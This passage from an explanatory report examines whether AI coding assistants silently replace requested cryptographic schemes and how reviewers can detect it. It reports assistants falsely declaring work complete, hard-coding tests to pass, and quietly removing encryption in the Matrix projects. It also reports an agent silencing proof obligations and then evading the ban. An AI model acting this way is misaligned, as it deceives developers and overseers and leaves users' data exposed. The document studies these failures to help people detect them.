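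The judge also can't compare a program with its request because, according to its instructions, it receives only the code and the list of vulnerabilities. If a prompt had asked for Argon2id with 64 MiB, the judge would probably flag a fast hash as weak key derivation, but it would have no reason to flag bcrypt or Argon2id with 19 MiB. It must also ignore comments, so it can't distinguish a change disclosed in a comment from an undisclosed one.

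In addition, a single fault of any kind makes a program count as vulnerable, whether or not the secure prompt mentioned that fault. Suppose a program involves ten independent security decisions and the model gets each one wrong 10% of the time. The share of programs with at least one fault is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

If the secure prompt completely eliminates one of those mistakes, the share becomes

1 − 0.9⁹ ≈ 61%

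In this example, the rate would fall by only four points even if models always followed the prompt on the point it stated. The 2.5-point drop in CIPHER could therefore have occurred even if models nearly always did what the secure prompt asked.

Longer programs may also give the judge more to flag. A program that stores its key, handles files and reports errors has more places for a fault than one with two short functions, and a prompt with more requirements may produce a longer program. Program length might help explain why Qwen2.5 Coder 7B, a small model, has the lowest rate in the table, and why GPT-5.1 Codex did worse with secure prompts than with insecure ones. The rates aren't adjusted for program length, so neither explanation has been tested.

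The judge also makes mistakes, and was about 86% accurate in a manual check of 210 programs. Manolov and colleagues report that they checked 9.33% of the programs, which matches the 2,250 from one model, but 210 is about 1.3% of the programs from all seven models. Errors that affect every kind of prompt equally would partly cancel in a comparison, but a difference of 2.5 points is small next to an error rate of about 14%.

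Encryption or message handling without authentication is among the most common faults, accounting for 4,332 findings, about a quarter of the total. Bare AES-CBC would introduce this fault into the notes service. The count combines all three kinds of prompt, so it doesn't show how often the fault appeared after a prompt had demanded authentication.

#### The target vulnerability

Each CIPHER task has a *target vulnerability*, the mistake the researchers deliberately put into an insecure reference solution. They separately measured how often this mistake appeared after the secure and insecure prompts.

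The target measure comes closer to measuring fidelity than the headline rate does, because it checks the point that the prompt addressed. Unrelated faults don't count, so program length should matter less. Manolov and colleagues report that secure prompts often made the target mistake less likely, which fits their hypothesis.

The measure checks only whether a program avoids the target vulnerability, so a program can pass without using the scheme the developer requested. For example, if the target is a fixed initialization vector and the request names AES-256-GCM, a program that uses AES-CBC with a random vector passes.

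### AES-256-GCM and ChaCha20-Poly1305 in Rust

Elsayed and colleagues named the scheme in every prompt of their Rust study. Their shortest prompt asked for a complete program that encrypts and decrypts with AES-256-GCM, using a specified library and version. Three longer prompts added general requirements, questions to answer before coding, or a list of mistakes to avoid. Four matching prompts named ChaCha20-Poly1305 instead. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and DeepSeek Coder answered each of the eight prompts ten times, for 240 programs in total.

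The security analysis covered only the 56 programs (23.3%) that compiled. The researchers' own analyser found a fault in 32 of them (57%).

| Finding | Programs, out of 56 |
|---|---|
| Unsafe error handling | 32 |
| One nonce used for two encryptions | 1 |
| Key written into the code | 1 |
| Removed library functions, or AES without an authenticated mode | 0 |

Every program in the 57% handles errors unsafely by calling `unwrap()` or `expect()`, which stop a Rust program when an operation fails. In the notes service, someone who altered a stored note might be able to crash the program that opened it, but the altered text would not reach the user, so GCM's protection would still work. The two serious faults, the repeated nonce described earlier and a program whose key was the phrase `an example very very secret key.`, are both misuses of the named scheme.

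The last row is the closest the study comes to a search for weaker substitutions, and it shows no cases. If the 56 programs were independent, zero cases would still be consistent with a true rate of up to about 5%. The analyser also had no rule to detect AES-GCM in a program that should have used ChaCha20-Poly1305.

#### An instruction the models didn't follow

The published counts do reveal one departure from an explicit instruction. The prompt that listed mistakes to avoid said not to use `unwrap()` on cryptographic operations and to handle errors properly. Seventeen programs written for that prompt compiled. At least 13 of them contained the error-handling fault, according to the following arithmetic:

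1. Of the 56 compiled programs, 24 did not have the fault.
2. DeepSeek Coder wrote 20 of those 24, all for other prompts.
3. At most four of the 17 programs can therefore be free of it.

Some of the 13 may have used `expect()`, which the prompt didn't name, but that is hardly the proper error handling requested. So a model can use the requested cipher and still fail to follow another instruction in the same short prompt. This supports the broad worry about whether models follow requests, but it isn't evidence that they replace named schemes.

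#### How much the counts can support

All three models are old, so the study is weak evidence of how current assistants behave. The sample is also smaller than it looks because the researchers set the *temperature*, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero. At that setting, a model tends to give the same or nearly the same answer each time it receives the same prompt.

The study's confidence intervals are too narrow because they treat 240 programs as independent, though the programs come from only 24 combinations of model and prompt. For example, DeepSeek Coder's 20 compiled programs came from only two of its eight prompts, so all ten attempts at each of those two must have compiled. The 20 may be two programs with minor variations.

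### Documented replacements

Accounts of whole projects provide different evidence because the developer makes many requests and the design can change along the way. *Bad Vibes*, from the campaign group Privacy International, describes how an experienced developer used AI coding tools to build a server and a messaging client for Matrix, an open protocol that lets people on independently run servers exchange messages.

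#### The server declared complete

The assistant assured the developer that the server was a "100% complete implementation", but the server kept much of its data only in memory and would lose it when the program stopped.

A Matrix server needs a lasting cryptographic identity so that others can recognise it. This server should have generated random keys once and stored them. Instead, it generated the same keys at every start, and every other installation would have had them too. Anyone who installed the software could then have impersonated every other server running it.

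This failure is serious and came with a false report, but it isn't clearly a substitution, because the server may have used the required signature scheme correctly apart from its predictable keys. The server would have kept the same identity after a restart, as the design required, so a test of a single installation could easily have missed the fault.

#### The client that lost its encryption

The messaging client is the clearest documented case of an assistant replacing a scheme. The developer's requests became more specific as the project went on:

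| Request | What the assistant delivered | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| A Matrix client | Unencrypted messages | Missing feature |
| End-to-end encryption for the client | A home-made scheme | Probably a weaker substitution |
| The Matrix encryption standard | Olm, an older Matrix component | Outdated protocol or library |
| Repairs to the encryption | Unencrypted messages again | Silent weaker substitution |

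End-to-end encryption lets only the sender and the recipients read a message. The second request didn't name an algorithm, but the client was supposed to follow the Matrix specification, which names one. The client used a home-made scheme instead, and only people using the same client could decrypt its messages. Privacy International suspected the scheme had other errors but didn't test for them.

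The third result is harder to classify. Privacy International describes Olm as a protocol that Matrix deprecated in 2024 and replaced with Vodozemac. But Olm is the name of both a protocol and an older library that implements it, and Vodozemac is a newer library for the same protocol. The assistant may have chosen the right scheme but an outdated library.

In the fourth result, the assistant removed the encryption after the developer pointed out problems, and it neither announced nor explained the change. The client still appeared to work. The assistant later began to add Vodozemac but never finished, so the only encrypted messages the client ever sent used the home-made scheme.

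The report records that the assistant gave inaccurate accounts of its work throughout. It doesn't identify the assistant or reproduce the prompts, so nobody can repeat the test or tell how a different model would have behaved. It also covers only one project, which shows that silent substitution happens but not how often.

#### An overclaim without a replacement

In another AI-assisted Matrix project, Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, claimed in a post to have built a complete Matrix server on its own platform. According to InfoQ's *Cloudflare's Matrix Homeserver Demo Sparks Debate over AI-Generated Code Claims* (2026), Matrix co-founder Matthew Hodgson replied that the post had "severely overclaimed the scope of the project" and that the server lacked core features. His criticism is evidence of missing work and an inaccurate description, but it doesn't establish that an assistant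 replaced a cryptographic scheme.

### Why an agent might depart from the request

Several explanations are plausible. Most of the evidence shows that agents run into the problem each one describes, but not that the problem leads them to replace a named scheme.

| Proposed cause | Evidence that the problem occurs | Evidence that it leads to a replacement |
|---|---|---|
| The library is missing or can't be installed | Good | Weak, from a task outside cryptography |
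| The model uses an outdated or invented interface | Good | Weak, from one project |
| The request specifies only part of the design | Strong | None for the part it does name |
| A check is easier to satisfy than the request | Good | Suggestive, from one project |

#### Missing libraries

Suppose an agent can't install the Argon2 package for the notes service. It could stop and report the problem, or it could use PBKDF2 from the standard library and deliver a working login page.

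Agents make this kind of change in other settings. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026) describes Claude Opus 4.6 solving problems in Brainfuck, a deliberately minimal programming language. When a textbook algorithm needs a building block that the agent doesn't have, the agent "silently rewrites the algorithm". Rewriting the algorithm is sensible when the task is to rotate a string, because any algorithm with the right output is acceptable. In password storage, the choice of algorithm is part of the requirement, so the same habit would be harmful.

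The cryptographic evidence so far suggests that generated code keeps the scheme the request names. In the ML-DSA migration study, some programs failed to build because they imported unavailable packages, but Alquwayfili reports none that switched to another signature scheme. Codex used built-in password functions in Ong and Vikati's test, but this isn't evidence of substitution because the prompts hadn't named a function to replace.

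#### Outdated and invented interfaces

Among the 184 Rust programs that didn't compile, Elsayed and colleagues attribute 41.3% of the errors to functions that don't exist. That figure may be too high, because some of these errors could be incorrect calls to real functions. The researchers give `generate_nonce()` as an example of a nonexistent function, but a function with that name appears in their prompt and in a program that compiled.

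Knowing the security rules didn't prevent the errors. When one prompt asked the models to explain how to generate keys and nonces securely before writing the code, only 6.7% of the resulting programs compiled, compared with 35% for the shortest prompt.

An agent that keeps getting compiler errors has a reason to abandon the library for something else. But the Rust study examined only first drafts, so it doesn't show what an agent would do next. In the Matrix client, an assistant used Olm, which is old software but perhaps not a different scheme.

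#### Partial specifications

Incomplete requests contribute to weak code. As described in the previous section, a general security instruction roughly halved GPT-5.5's misuse rate in Java. CIPHER's unrelated faults may have the same cause if its prompts did not specify those points.

This cause can't explain why code departs from a scheme that the request named. It is more relevant when a developer names a scheme indirectly. "Use the Matrix standard" is a definite request to someone who knows the current specification, but an assistant with outdated information may interpret it differently.

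#### Checks that are easier to satisfy

An agent that has to make tests pass may stop once they do. In the Matrix server project, the developer asked for tests, and the assistant hard-coded values and program logic so that its faulty code would pass them, instead of fixing it.

The same pressure could explain why the client lost its encryption, since removing a broken encryption layer lets messages through again. The assistant may instead have been unable to implement the standard. Telling these explanations apart would require the assistant's working notes, or a repeat of the project with a test that fails on unencrypted messages.

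#### Deciding that something else is good enough

The best evidence on how agents justify not meeting a requirement comes from ordinary software tasks. In *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents*, Wang and Zhang (2026) study what they call *specification satisficing*, in which an agent considers a choice that meets a requirement but then commits to one that doesn't, for a reason it accepts.

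In one task, an agent running DeepSeek V4 Flash had to write a function that repaired failed fields "while preserving structured fields". It considered a design that did this, then chose one that could overwrite the good fields. In its reasoning, it described the chosen design as "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable". The finished code failed two of 69 tests.

To find such choices, the researchers interrupted agents just before they wrote code on 113 tasks. They asked each agent where it had concluded that it could handle a requirement differently from how the task stated it. GPT-5.6 Luna reported 90 satisficing choices across 61 tasks, and DeepSeek V4 Flash reported 227 across 105 tasks. The researchers sorted these choices into four types. The last column gives hypothetical examples of the types for the notes service.

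| Type of reason | GPT-5.6 Luna | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Possible example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinterpreting the requirement | 36 | 77 | "Argon2id" only means a salted password hash |
| Narrowing its scope | 22 | 95 | Nobody will alter the database, so notes need no tag |
| Lowering the standard | 19 | 32 | 19 MiB is enough for a small service |
| Seeing a conflict | 13 | 23 | The project should avoid new packages, so PBKDF2 will do |

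The agents then had to check each reported choice against the task before continuing. With this procedure, Luna's average success rate rose from 44.25% to 50.22%. On the 61 tasks where it had reported satisficing in the first run, the rate rose from 47.1% to 55.7%. On the other 52 tasks, it rose from 40.9% to 42.3%. The larger gain on the first group suggests that some failures came from the agent's choices rather than a lack of ability.

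The counts are less certain. Asking an agent for departures may encourage it to come up with some, and the counts include cases where the agent was still undecided. Two AI systems labelled the reports, and a researcher checked only the labels they disagreed on. The labels describe what the agent reported before coding, not whether the final program broke the requirement. Wang and Zhang therefore make satisficing a credible cause of silent substitution, but they don't show that it is a cause in cryptography.

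### The unmeasured rate

To measure silent substitution, a study has to name a scheme in its request, compare the code with that scheme and record what the assistant disclosed. None of the main sources does all three systematically.

| Source | Does the request name a scheme? | Does someone compare the code with it? | Is disclosure recorded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manolov and colleagues | Sometimes | No | No |
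| Elsayed and colleagues | Yes | Only in part | No |
| Alquwayfili | Yes | Yes, for one task | Not scored |
| Privacy International | Yes, in later requests | Informally | Yes, for one project |

The rate of silent substitution is therefore unmeasured. CIPHER's 71.7% and the Rust study's 57% don't estimate it, because both include faults that can occur even when the code uses the named scheme. The lack of substitutions in 56 Rust programs doesn't show that the rate is low either.

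A useful experiment could give current agents many tasks in two versions, one that names the scheme and a baseline that leaves it open. Only some agents should have the required library, which would test whether a missing library leads to weaker cryptography. Of the proposed causes, this is the easiest to control.

The reviewer would need the request, the finished code and the agent's final report. The results should also count attempts where the agent stopped and explained that it couldn't provide the scheme. A benchmark that required working code would score those attempts as failures, but a developer who asked for Argon2id is safer with an honest refusal than with a login page that uses SHA-256.

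## Checks that reveal the substitution

A reviewer can find out whether an assistant replaced the named scheme in a particular program without knowing how often assistants do so. The reviewer has the request and the code, and can usually run the code too. No single check is enough, because each compares the program with something different and so misses different faults.

### Reading the code and the stored records

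The easiest check is to read the dependency list. If the language's standard library has no Argon2 and no installed package provides it, the notes service can't be storing Argon2id records unless it contains its own implementation. Finding such a package is weaker evidence, since a project can install a package and never call it.

The reviewer should start at the registration page and at the function that saves a note, and follow the code down to the library calls without treating function names or comments as evidence. This can expose a SHA-256 fallback that never runs on the developer's machine, or a `note_id` argument that never reaches the cipher.

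Even the code of a call can show a different cipher mode from the one that runs. Olaiya and Nadkarni (2025), in *From base cases to backdoors*, analysed 5,704 calls to cryptographic functions in Android apps. In some calls the visible setting was AES in GCM mode, but string operations changed it to ECB when the program ran. The researchers reported 161 apps with highly evasive code to Google as possible backdoors. Printing the cipher's name at run time, just before the call, would reveal the change.

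A stored password record is also quick to inspect. Argon2 libraries usually write one in this form:

```
$argon2id$v=19$m=65536,t=3,p=4$<salt>$<output>
```

The fields of a stored Argon2id password hash give the function, its version, the memory in kibibytes, the passes, the lanes, and then the salt and output in Base64. A short script can compare these fields with the design and catch a missing Argon2id label, a memory setting of 64 instead of 65536, or a short salt. It can also check every row of the production database, where it would find records that a fallback had stored.

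However, the label is only text, and a program can write it in front of anything:

```
digest = sha256(salt + password)
record = "$argon2id$v=19$m=65536,t=3,p=4$"
         + base64(salt) + "$" + base64(digest)
```

A SHA-256 digest is 32 bytes, the same length as the design's Argon2id output, so this record passes every comparison above. To detect the substitution, the reviewer registers a known password, runs it and the record's salt through a separate Argon2 library, and checks whether the output matches the stored hash.

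### Known answers and independent implementations

A known-answer test needs published inputs and outputs. One widely published case for AES-256-GCM uses a key, a 96-bit nonce and a 16-byte message that are all zeros, with no associated data. The correct result is:

```
ciphertext   cea7403d4d606b6e074ec5d3baf39d18
tag          d0d1c8a799996bf0265b98b5d48ab919
```

AES-CBC or a home-made cipher would fail this test, but three weaker programs could pass it. Plain AES-CTR can produce the same ciphertext, so the test must also compare the tag. A program that drops the note's identifier also passes, because this case has no associated data. So does a program that always uses a nonce of twelve zero bytes. A useful set of cases therefore includes associated data and nonces that nobody would hard-code by accident.

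The notes service draws a new nonce for every note, so its output changes each time. A developer can deal with this in three ways:

1. Split the function in two. The inner one takes the nonce as an argument, and the outer one draws it at random. The test calls the inner function. This is simple, but it leaves the outer function untested, and other code might start calling the inner one with a constant.
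2. Replace the random number generator during the test with one that returns chosen bytes. This tests the function that the service really uses. If the program ignores the generator and uses a constant, its output won't match.
3. Leave the program alone, take the nonce it returns with the ciphertext, and recompute the result with a separate implementation. The same method works for a password record, which contains its own salt.

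The third method is one half of an interoperability test. In the other half, the separate implementation encrypts a note and the service decrypts it. Testing both directions, as the ML-DSA study did, finds differences in format as well as algorithms. For example, one program might authenticate the identifier 17 as two text characters and the other as an eight-byte number.

A fixed nonce passes an interoperability test in both directions, because the separate implementation accepts any 96-bit nonce and decrypts each note correctly.

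### Tampering, repetition and cost

A tampering test should change one bit in every byte of the nonce, the ciphertext and the tag, and also try a different identifier. It should count only the library's authentication error as a pass, because the padding and text-conversion errors described earlier can make AES-CBC look protected. It should also cut the tag to four bytes, because a service that accepts one that short lets an attacker forge a note in about four billion guesses.

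Tampering tests miss some faults in code that authenticates its data. If the code uses `sha256(key + message)` instead of HMAC, flipping any bit of the message changes the hash, so the code passes the tests even though an attacker can extend the message undetected. A known-answer test for HMAC would catch the substitution.

To find repeated nonces, the reviewer encrypts the same note 1,000 times and checks that all the nonces differ. This catches a constant nonce, or a program that sends one random nonce and then zeros. Restarting the service halfway through also catches a counter or seeded generator that starts over.

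Looking for repeats in a thousand encryptions is unlikely to catch a nonce with only four random bytes, because a repeat would appear in only about one in 8,600 runs of the test. The reviewer can find the fault by checking each byte position separately, since eight of the twelve positions never change in the faulty program, whereas the design has all twelve vary.

A tester can also measure the memory and processor time that a password hash uses. At the design's settings, one login should raise the program's peak memory by about 64 MiB and use about as much processor time as a separate Argon2 library does on the same machine. Processor time is a better measure than elapsed time, because a program that sleeps for a tenth of a second uses almost none. This check catches bare SHA-256 and the 64 KiB mistake without relying on the record's label, but it misses a program that runs Argon2id, throws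 the result away and stores a SHA-256 hash.

### An acceptance test for the notes service

In the following pseudocode, `other` is an independent implementation:

```
# Login record
r = parse(store("a test password"))
expect r.function == "argon2id"
expect (r.memory, r.passes, r.lanes) == (65536, 3, 4)
expect length(r.salt) == 16 and length(r.output) == 32
expect r.output == other.argon2id("a test password", r.salt,
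                     memory=65536, passes=3, lanes=4, length=32)
expect parse(store("a test password")).salt != r.salt

# Key for notes
expect note_key(master) == other.hkdf_sha256(master,
                             info="notes", length=32)

# Notes, in both directions
box = encrypt_note(key, note, id=17)
expect other.decrypt(key, box, id=17) == note
expect decrypt_note(key, other.encrypt(key, note, id=17),
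                    id=17) == note

# Tampering
for each byte of box.nonce, box.ciphertext, box.tag:
    flip its lowest bit
    expect AuthenticationError from decrypt_note
    restore it
expect AuthenticationError from decrypt_note(key, box, id=42)

# Repetition, with a restart halfway
nonces = the nonces from 1,000 encryptions of one note
expect all different, and every byte position to vary
```

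The weaker version of the notes service fails the first comparison in each of the first three parts. Subtler faults get further:

| Fault | A check it passes | A check that finds it |
|---|---|---|
| SHA-256 under an Argon2id label | Parsing the record | Recomputing the output with another library |
| Argon2id with 64 KiB | Recomputing with the record's own settings | Comparing the settings with the design |
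| Bare hash as the note key | Every encryption test that takes the key from the program | Recomputing the key with HKDF |
| AES-CBC alone | Flipping the last byte, most of the time | Decryption by an independent GCM |
| Identifier dropped in both functions | Altering the nonce, ciphertext or tag | Decrypting note 17 as note 42 |
| Fixed nonce | Interoperability and tampering | Repeated encryption |

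The test should run in the same environment as production, because a library missing there would trigger any fallback to SHA-256. The expected values should come from the design, not from the assistant that wrote the code. Someone has to check separately that the master key is random.

### Proving the code correct

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes how coding agents wrote and verified security software in SPARK, a subset of the programming language Ada designed for mathematical proof. The agents, which ran on GPT-5.5 and later on Claude Opus 4.8, produced classical and post-quantum cryptography, programs for several network protocols including SSH and TLS 1.3, and a Matrix client. Philipp, who works at the German security company secunet, directed the agents and reviewed the results but wrote none of the code or proofs.

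A program called GNATprove breaks each claim about the code into *proof obligations*, which are statements that must hold for every possible input. One obligation might be that an array index never goes out of range. GNATprove proved all 49,280 obligations, though 5,039 of them concern a hash map that a person wrote.

The total combines claims of very different strength. For the hash functions, AES and X25519 (a key exchange method), the proofs show that the code computes the function defined in a mathematical model. For every post-quantum scheme and protocol program, they mainly show that the code can't crash from errors such as overflow or reading outside an array. No proof covers the security of a protocol.

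The proofs also meant that careful work took much less human time. FrodoKEM, a post-quantum scheme for agreeing on keys, took about six hours of supervision, while a junior developer needed about six weeks for a comparable version. Philipp estimates a saving of 20 to 40 times but calls this single comparison illustrative.

#### Three failures and the checks that found them

Before encrypting a message, FrodoKEM packs its bits into a grid of numbers. The agent's encoder always put two bits into each number, which is right for the smallest parameter set but wrong for the larger ones. The code satisfied every proof obligation because the obligations covered run-time errors, not the packing rule. It also passed the published test values for the smallest set. Only the known-answer tests for the larger sets exposed the fault. A reviewer of the notes service could miss a similar fault by testing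 AES-GCM only with a 128-bit key or with no associated data.

The second failure was in SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers. Both sides derive their encryption keys by hashing a shared secret K, a hash H of the key exchange, a letter X that labels the key, and a session identifier. The agent swapped two of the fields:

```
required   HASH(K || H || X || session_id)
written    HASH(K || X || H || session_id)
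```

Again the code satisfied every obligation, since none of them specified the order. The handshake with OpenSSH, an independent implementation, also appeared to succeed, because the handshake depends on H and not on the derived keys. The first encrypted packet then failed to decrypt. If the agent had tested its program only against a copy of itself, both sides would have made the same swap and the connection would have worked. The swap violates the standard, but nothing suggests that it makes the keys easier to guess.

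The third failure resembles silent substitution more closely. In the first version of ML-KEM, another post-quantum scheme, the agent couldn't prove some obligations. It added a `pragma Assume` statement, which tells GNATprove to accept a fact without proof, and reported success. A human reviewer found it. Philipp then banned this use in the agent's instructions, and the agent began using a different setting to exclude code from proof altogether. Philipp couldn't ban that setting completely because some code legitimately needs it, so human review remains the safeguard.

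| Fault | What it passed | What found it |
|---|---|---|
| FrodoKEM encoder | Proof, and test values for the smallest parameter set | Known-answer tests for the larger sets |
| SSH key derivation | Proof and the opening handshake | The first encrypted packet sent to OpenSSH |
| Silenced proof obligations | GNATprove | Human review |

None of these proofs covers timing either. Philipp used two tools to look for secrets that affect how long the code runs, and describes the results as validated rather than proven.

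A proof can establish that code computes SHA-256 for every input, but the code would still be wrong for the notes service's passwords. To find the substitution, someone has to compare the specification with the request. Proof is therefore most useful after the reviewer has settled which function the program should compute.

### Misuse detectors

Static analysers examine code without running it, so a team can apply them to every change. Specialised misuse detectors have rules specific to cryptography, while general analysers look for many kinds of fault. In *Evaluating Cryptographic API Misuse Detectors for Go*, Andersson and Monperrus (2026) ran one specialised detector, Gopher, and three general analysers on 328 open-source projects that depend on cryptography. They sorted the tools' rules into 14 categories.

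| Tool | Categories covered | Projects it could analyse | Detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 13 | 253 | 1,266 |
| Gosec | 6 | 328 | 4,196 |
| CodeQL | 5 | 301 | 256 |
| Snyk Code | 4 | 328 | 1,755 |

Only Gopher checks for short or predictable salts and low iteration counts, but it failed to finish on nearly a quarter of the projects. The 14 categories also leave out two of the notes service's main faults, which are hashing a password with a fast hash and dropping the associated data. CodeQL has a rule against fast password hashes, described in the first section, but this comparison didn't include it.

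The four tools flagged 6,152 different lines between them, but all four flagged the same line in only about 80 cases (1.3%). All four reported the same 80 findings about TLS settings, so nearly all of the overlap concerns secure connections rather than stored data.

Andersson and Monperrus had no list of true faults to compare the detections with, so the 7,473 detections are not all confirmed misuses. In small samples of TLS findings, all five that all four tools reported were real, while three of five that only Gosec reported were false. Gopher also flagged every use of ChaCha20 without built-in authentication, including uses where the program authenticated the result separately. A reviewer would have to check such warnings by hand, because encrypt-then-authenticate can be a sound design.

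Detectors also miss weak code that looks unusual. Olaiya and Nadkarni built 23 basic test cases from patterns in real Android apps and ran six tools on them, including CodeQL and the specialised detectors CryptoGuard and CogniCrypt. At least one tool fully detected the misuse in five cases. In 12 cases, no tool could interpret the code. Generated code may be more conventional than these apps, in which case the tools would do better on it.

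Coverage also depends on the language. Rust has no widely adopted specialised detector, and Elsayed and colleagues found general analysers insufficient for subtle faults in authenticated encryption, so they wrote their own detector. For Python, Morkonda and colleagues found that CodeQL's rules detected no instances of six kinds of weakness in their generated programs, so they used GPT-4o to look for those six instead. One of the six was poorly protected credentials, the category that includes weak password storage.

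### Language models as reviewers

A language model can recognise a fault that no rule describes and can read the request alongside the code. But published comparisons show that false alarms are a serious problem, at least in older models. Masood and Vargas Martin's *Beyond Rules* (2025) tested GPT-4o-mini and three static analysers on two collections of Java programs, each containing both misuse and sound code.

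| Reviewer | CryptoAPI: misuse found, of 144 | CryptoAPI: sound code flagged, of 37 | OWASP: misuse found, of 477 | OWASP: sound code flagged, of 498 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 141 | 37 | 477 | 498 |
| CryptoGuard | 120 | 19 | 437 | 27 |
| CogniCrypt 4.0.1 | 113 | 28 | 259 | 200 |
| Snyk Code | 93 | 30 | 477 | 498 |

GPT-4o-mini flagged every sound program in both the CryptoAPI and OWASP collections. Masood and Vargas Martin rank it first on CryptoAPI, with an F1 score of 87.6%. F1 combines the share of faults found with the share of warnings that are correct. But 144 of the 181 CryptoAPI programs contain misuse, so flagging every program would score 88.6%. The ranking is therefore no evidence that the model could tell sound code from weak code. CryptoGuard could do so on the OWASP collection, where it found 92% of the faults and flagged only 5% of the sound programs.

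The researchers attribute many of the false alarms to the way they counted responses, because the model often recommended good practice and they recorded this as a report of misuse. They also tested Llama 3.0, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash on samples of 30 programs. Llama and Claude flagged all the sound code in their samples, while Gemini cleared a few programs. All four models date from 2024, so the rates can't be applied to current models.

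*CryptoScope* (2025) retrieves relevant cryptographic knowledge for a language model and has the model reason step by step about flaws in a program's cryptographic logic. It found nine previously unreported flaws across 20 open-source projects. This is good evidence that such a reviewer can find real flaws, but the count doesn't include the false alarms that somebody had to rule out.

A team can test in an afternoon whether its own reviewer model distinguishes correct code from weaker code. It gives the reviewer the request with the correct notes service, then the same request with each of the weaker versions. If the reviewer also objects to the correct version, it isn't telling them apart, however well it explains its objections. The prompt must include the request, which CIPHER's judge was not given.

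### Whether developers notice

An assistant's user is the first person who could catch a substitution. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave 47 people security-related programming tasks and let some of them use an AI assistant. Those with the assistant wrote significantly less secure code and were more likely to believe that their code was secure. Participants who distrusted the assistant and wrote precise prompts had fewer vulnerabilities in their code. The assistant used an OpenAI model that is now long outdated.

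Sandoval and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant difference in security between developers with and without an assistant. Their tasks involved pointers and arrays in C, and Morkonda and colleagues doubt that the finding applies to other work. The type of task may explain much of the disagreement. A pointer mistake often crashes the program, so the developer sees it, while a weak password hash never causes an error.

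Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026), in *The AI tool can’t make it any worse*, studied password storage by watching 21 computer science students add user registration to a Java application in late 2023. They told some students to store passwords securely, some to use an AI tool and some to do both, and gave the rest neither instruction.

Seven students protected the passwords in some way. The five who received neither instruction did not, but none of them got storage to work at all. ChatGPT gave one student several suggestions, including using bcrypt, and the student adopted all of them except bcrypt.

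Doing without an external library can lead to weaker cryptography, as it did for two students. ChatGPT suggested bcrypt to both. One wanted to avoid an external library and asked for plain Java, while the other had trouble importing bcrypt and told ChatGPT that adding libraries wasn't possible. ChatGPT then gave both of them SHA-256, in one case without a salt. Java's standard library includes PBKDF2, which a third student used, so the restriction didn't require a fast hash. Neither student had initially asked for bcrypt, so this isn't strictly a substitution, but developers who do name a scheme should watch for the same change.

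The study's security score understates how much the choice of hash matters. One of these students earned 5 points out of 7 with salted SHA-256, and another earned 6 with bcrypt at cost 10. At the guess rates given earlier, an attacker can test passwords against the SHA-256 hash about 3.3 million times as fast as against the bcrypt hash.

In a second experiment in 2024, researchers gave the same task to 80 freelance developers. Of the 40 who received no security instruction, 32 first submitted what the researchers counted as plaintext, compared with 9 of the 40 who received one. The researchers asked all 41 to revise their work, and six declined. All six had used Base64, and three were confident that the passwords were "encrypted".

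Among freelancers told both to use AI and to store passwords securely, those who reported using an assistant scored significantly higher than those who didn't. The freelancers chose whether to follow the AI instruction, so the assistant may not fully explain the difference. Telling freelancers to use AI without asking for secure storage didn't help. Even after the request to revise, that group averaged 3.4 points, while the group given neither instruction averaged 5.2.

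Fourteen of the 21 students said they didn't trust the assistant's security suggestions, and eleven stressed the need to check its answers, but only two checked every piece of code before using it. One of those two was the student who submitted salted SHA-256. Careful reading doesn't help a developer who doesn't know that a fast hash is a problem, but a test that parses the stored record would have caught it immediately.
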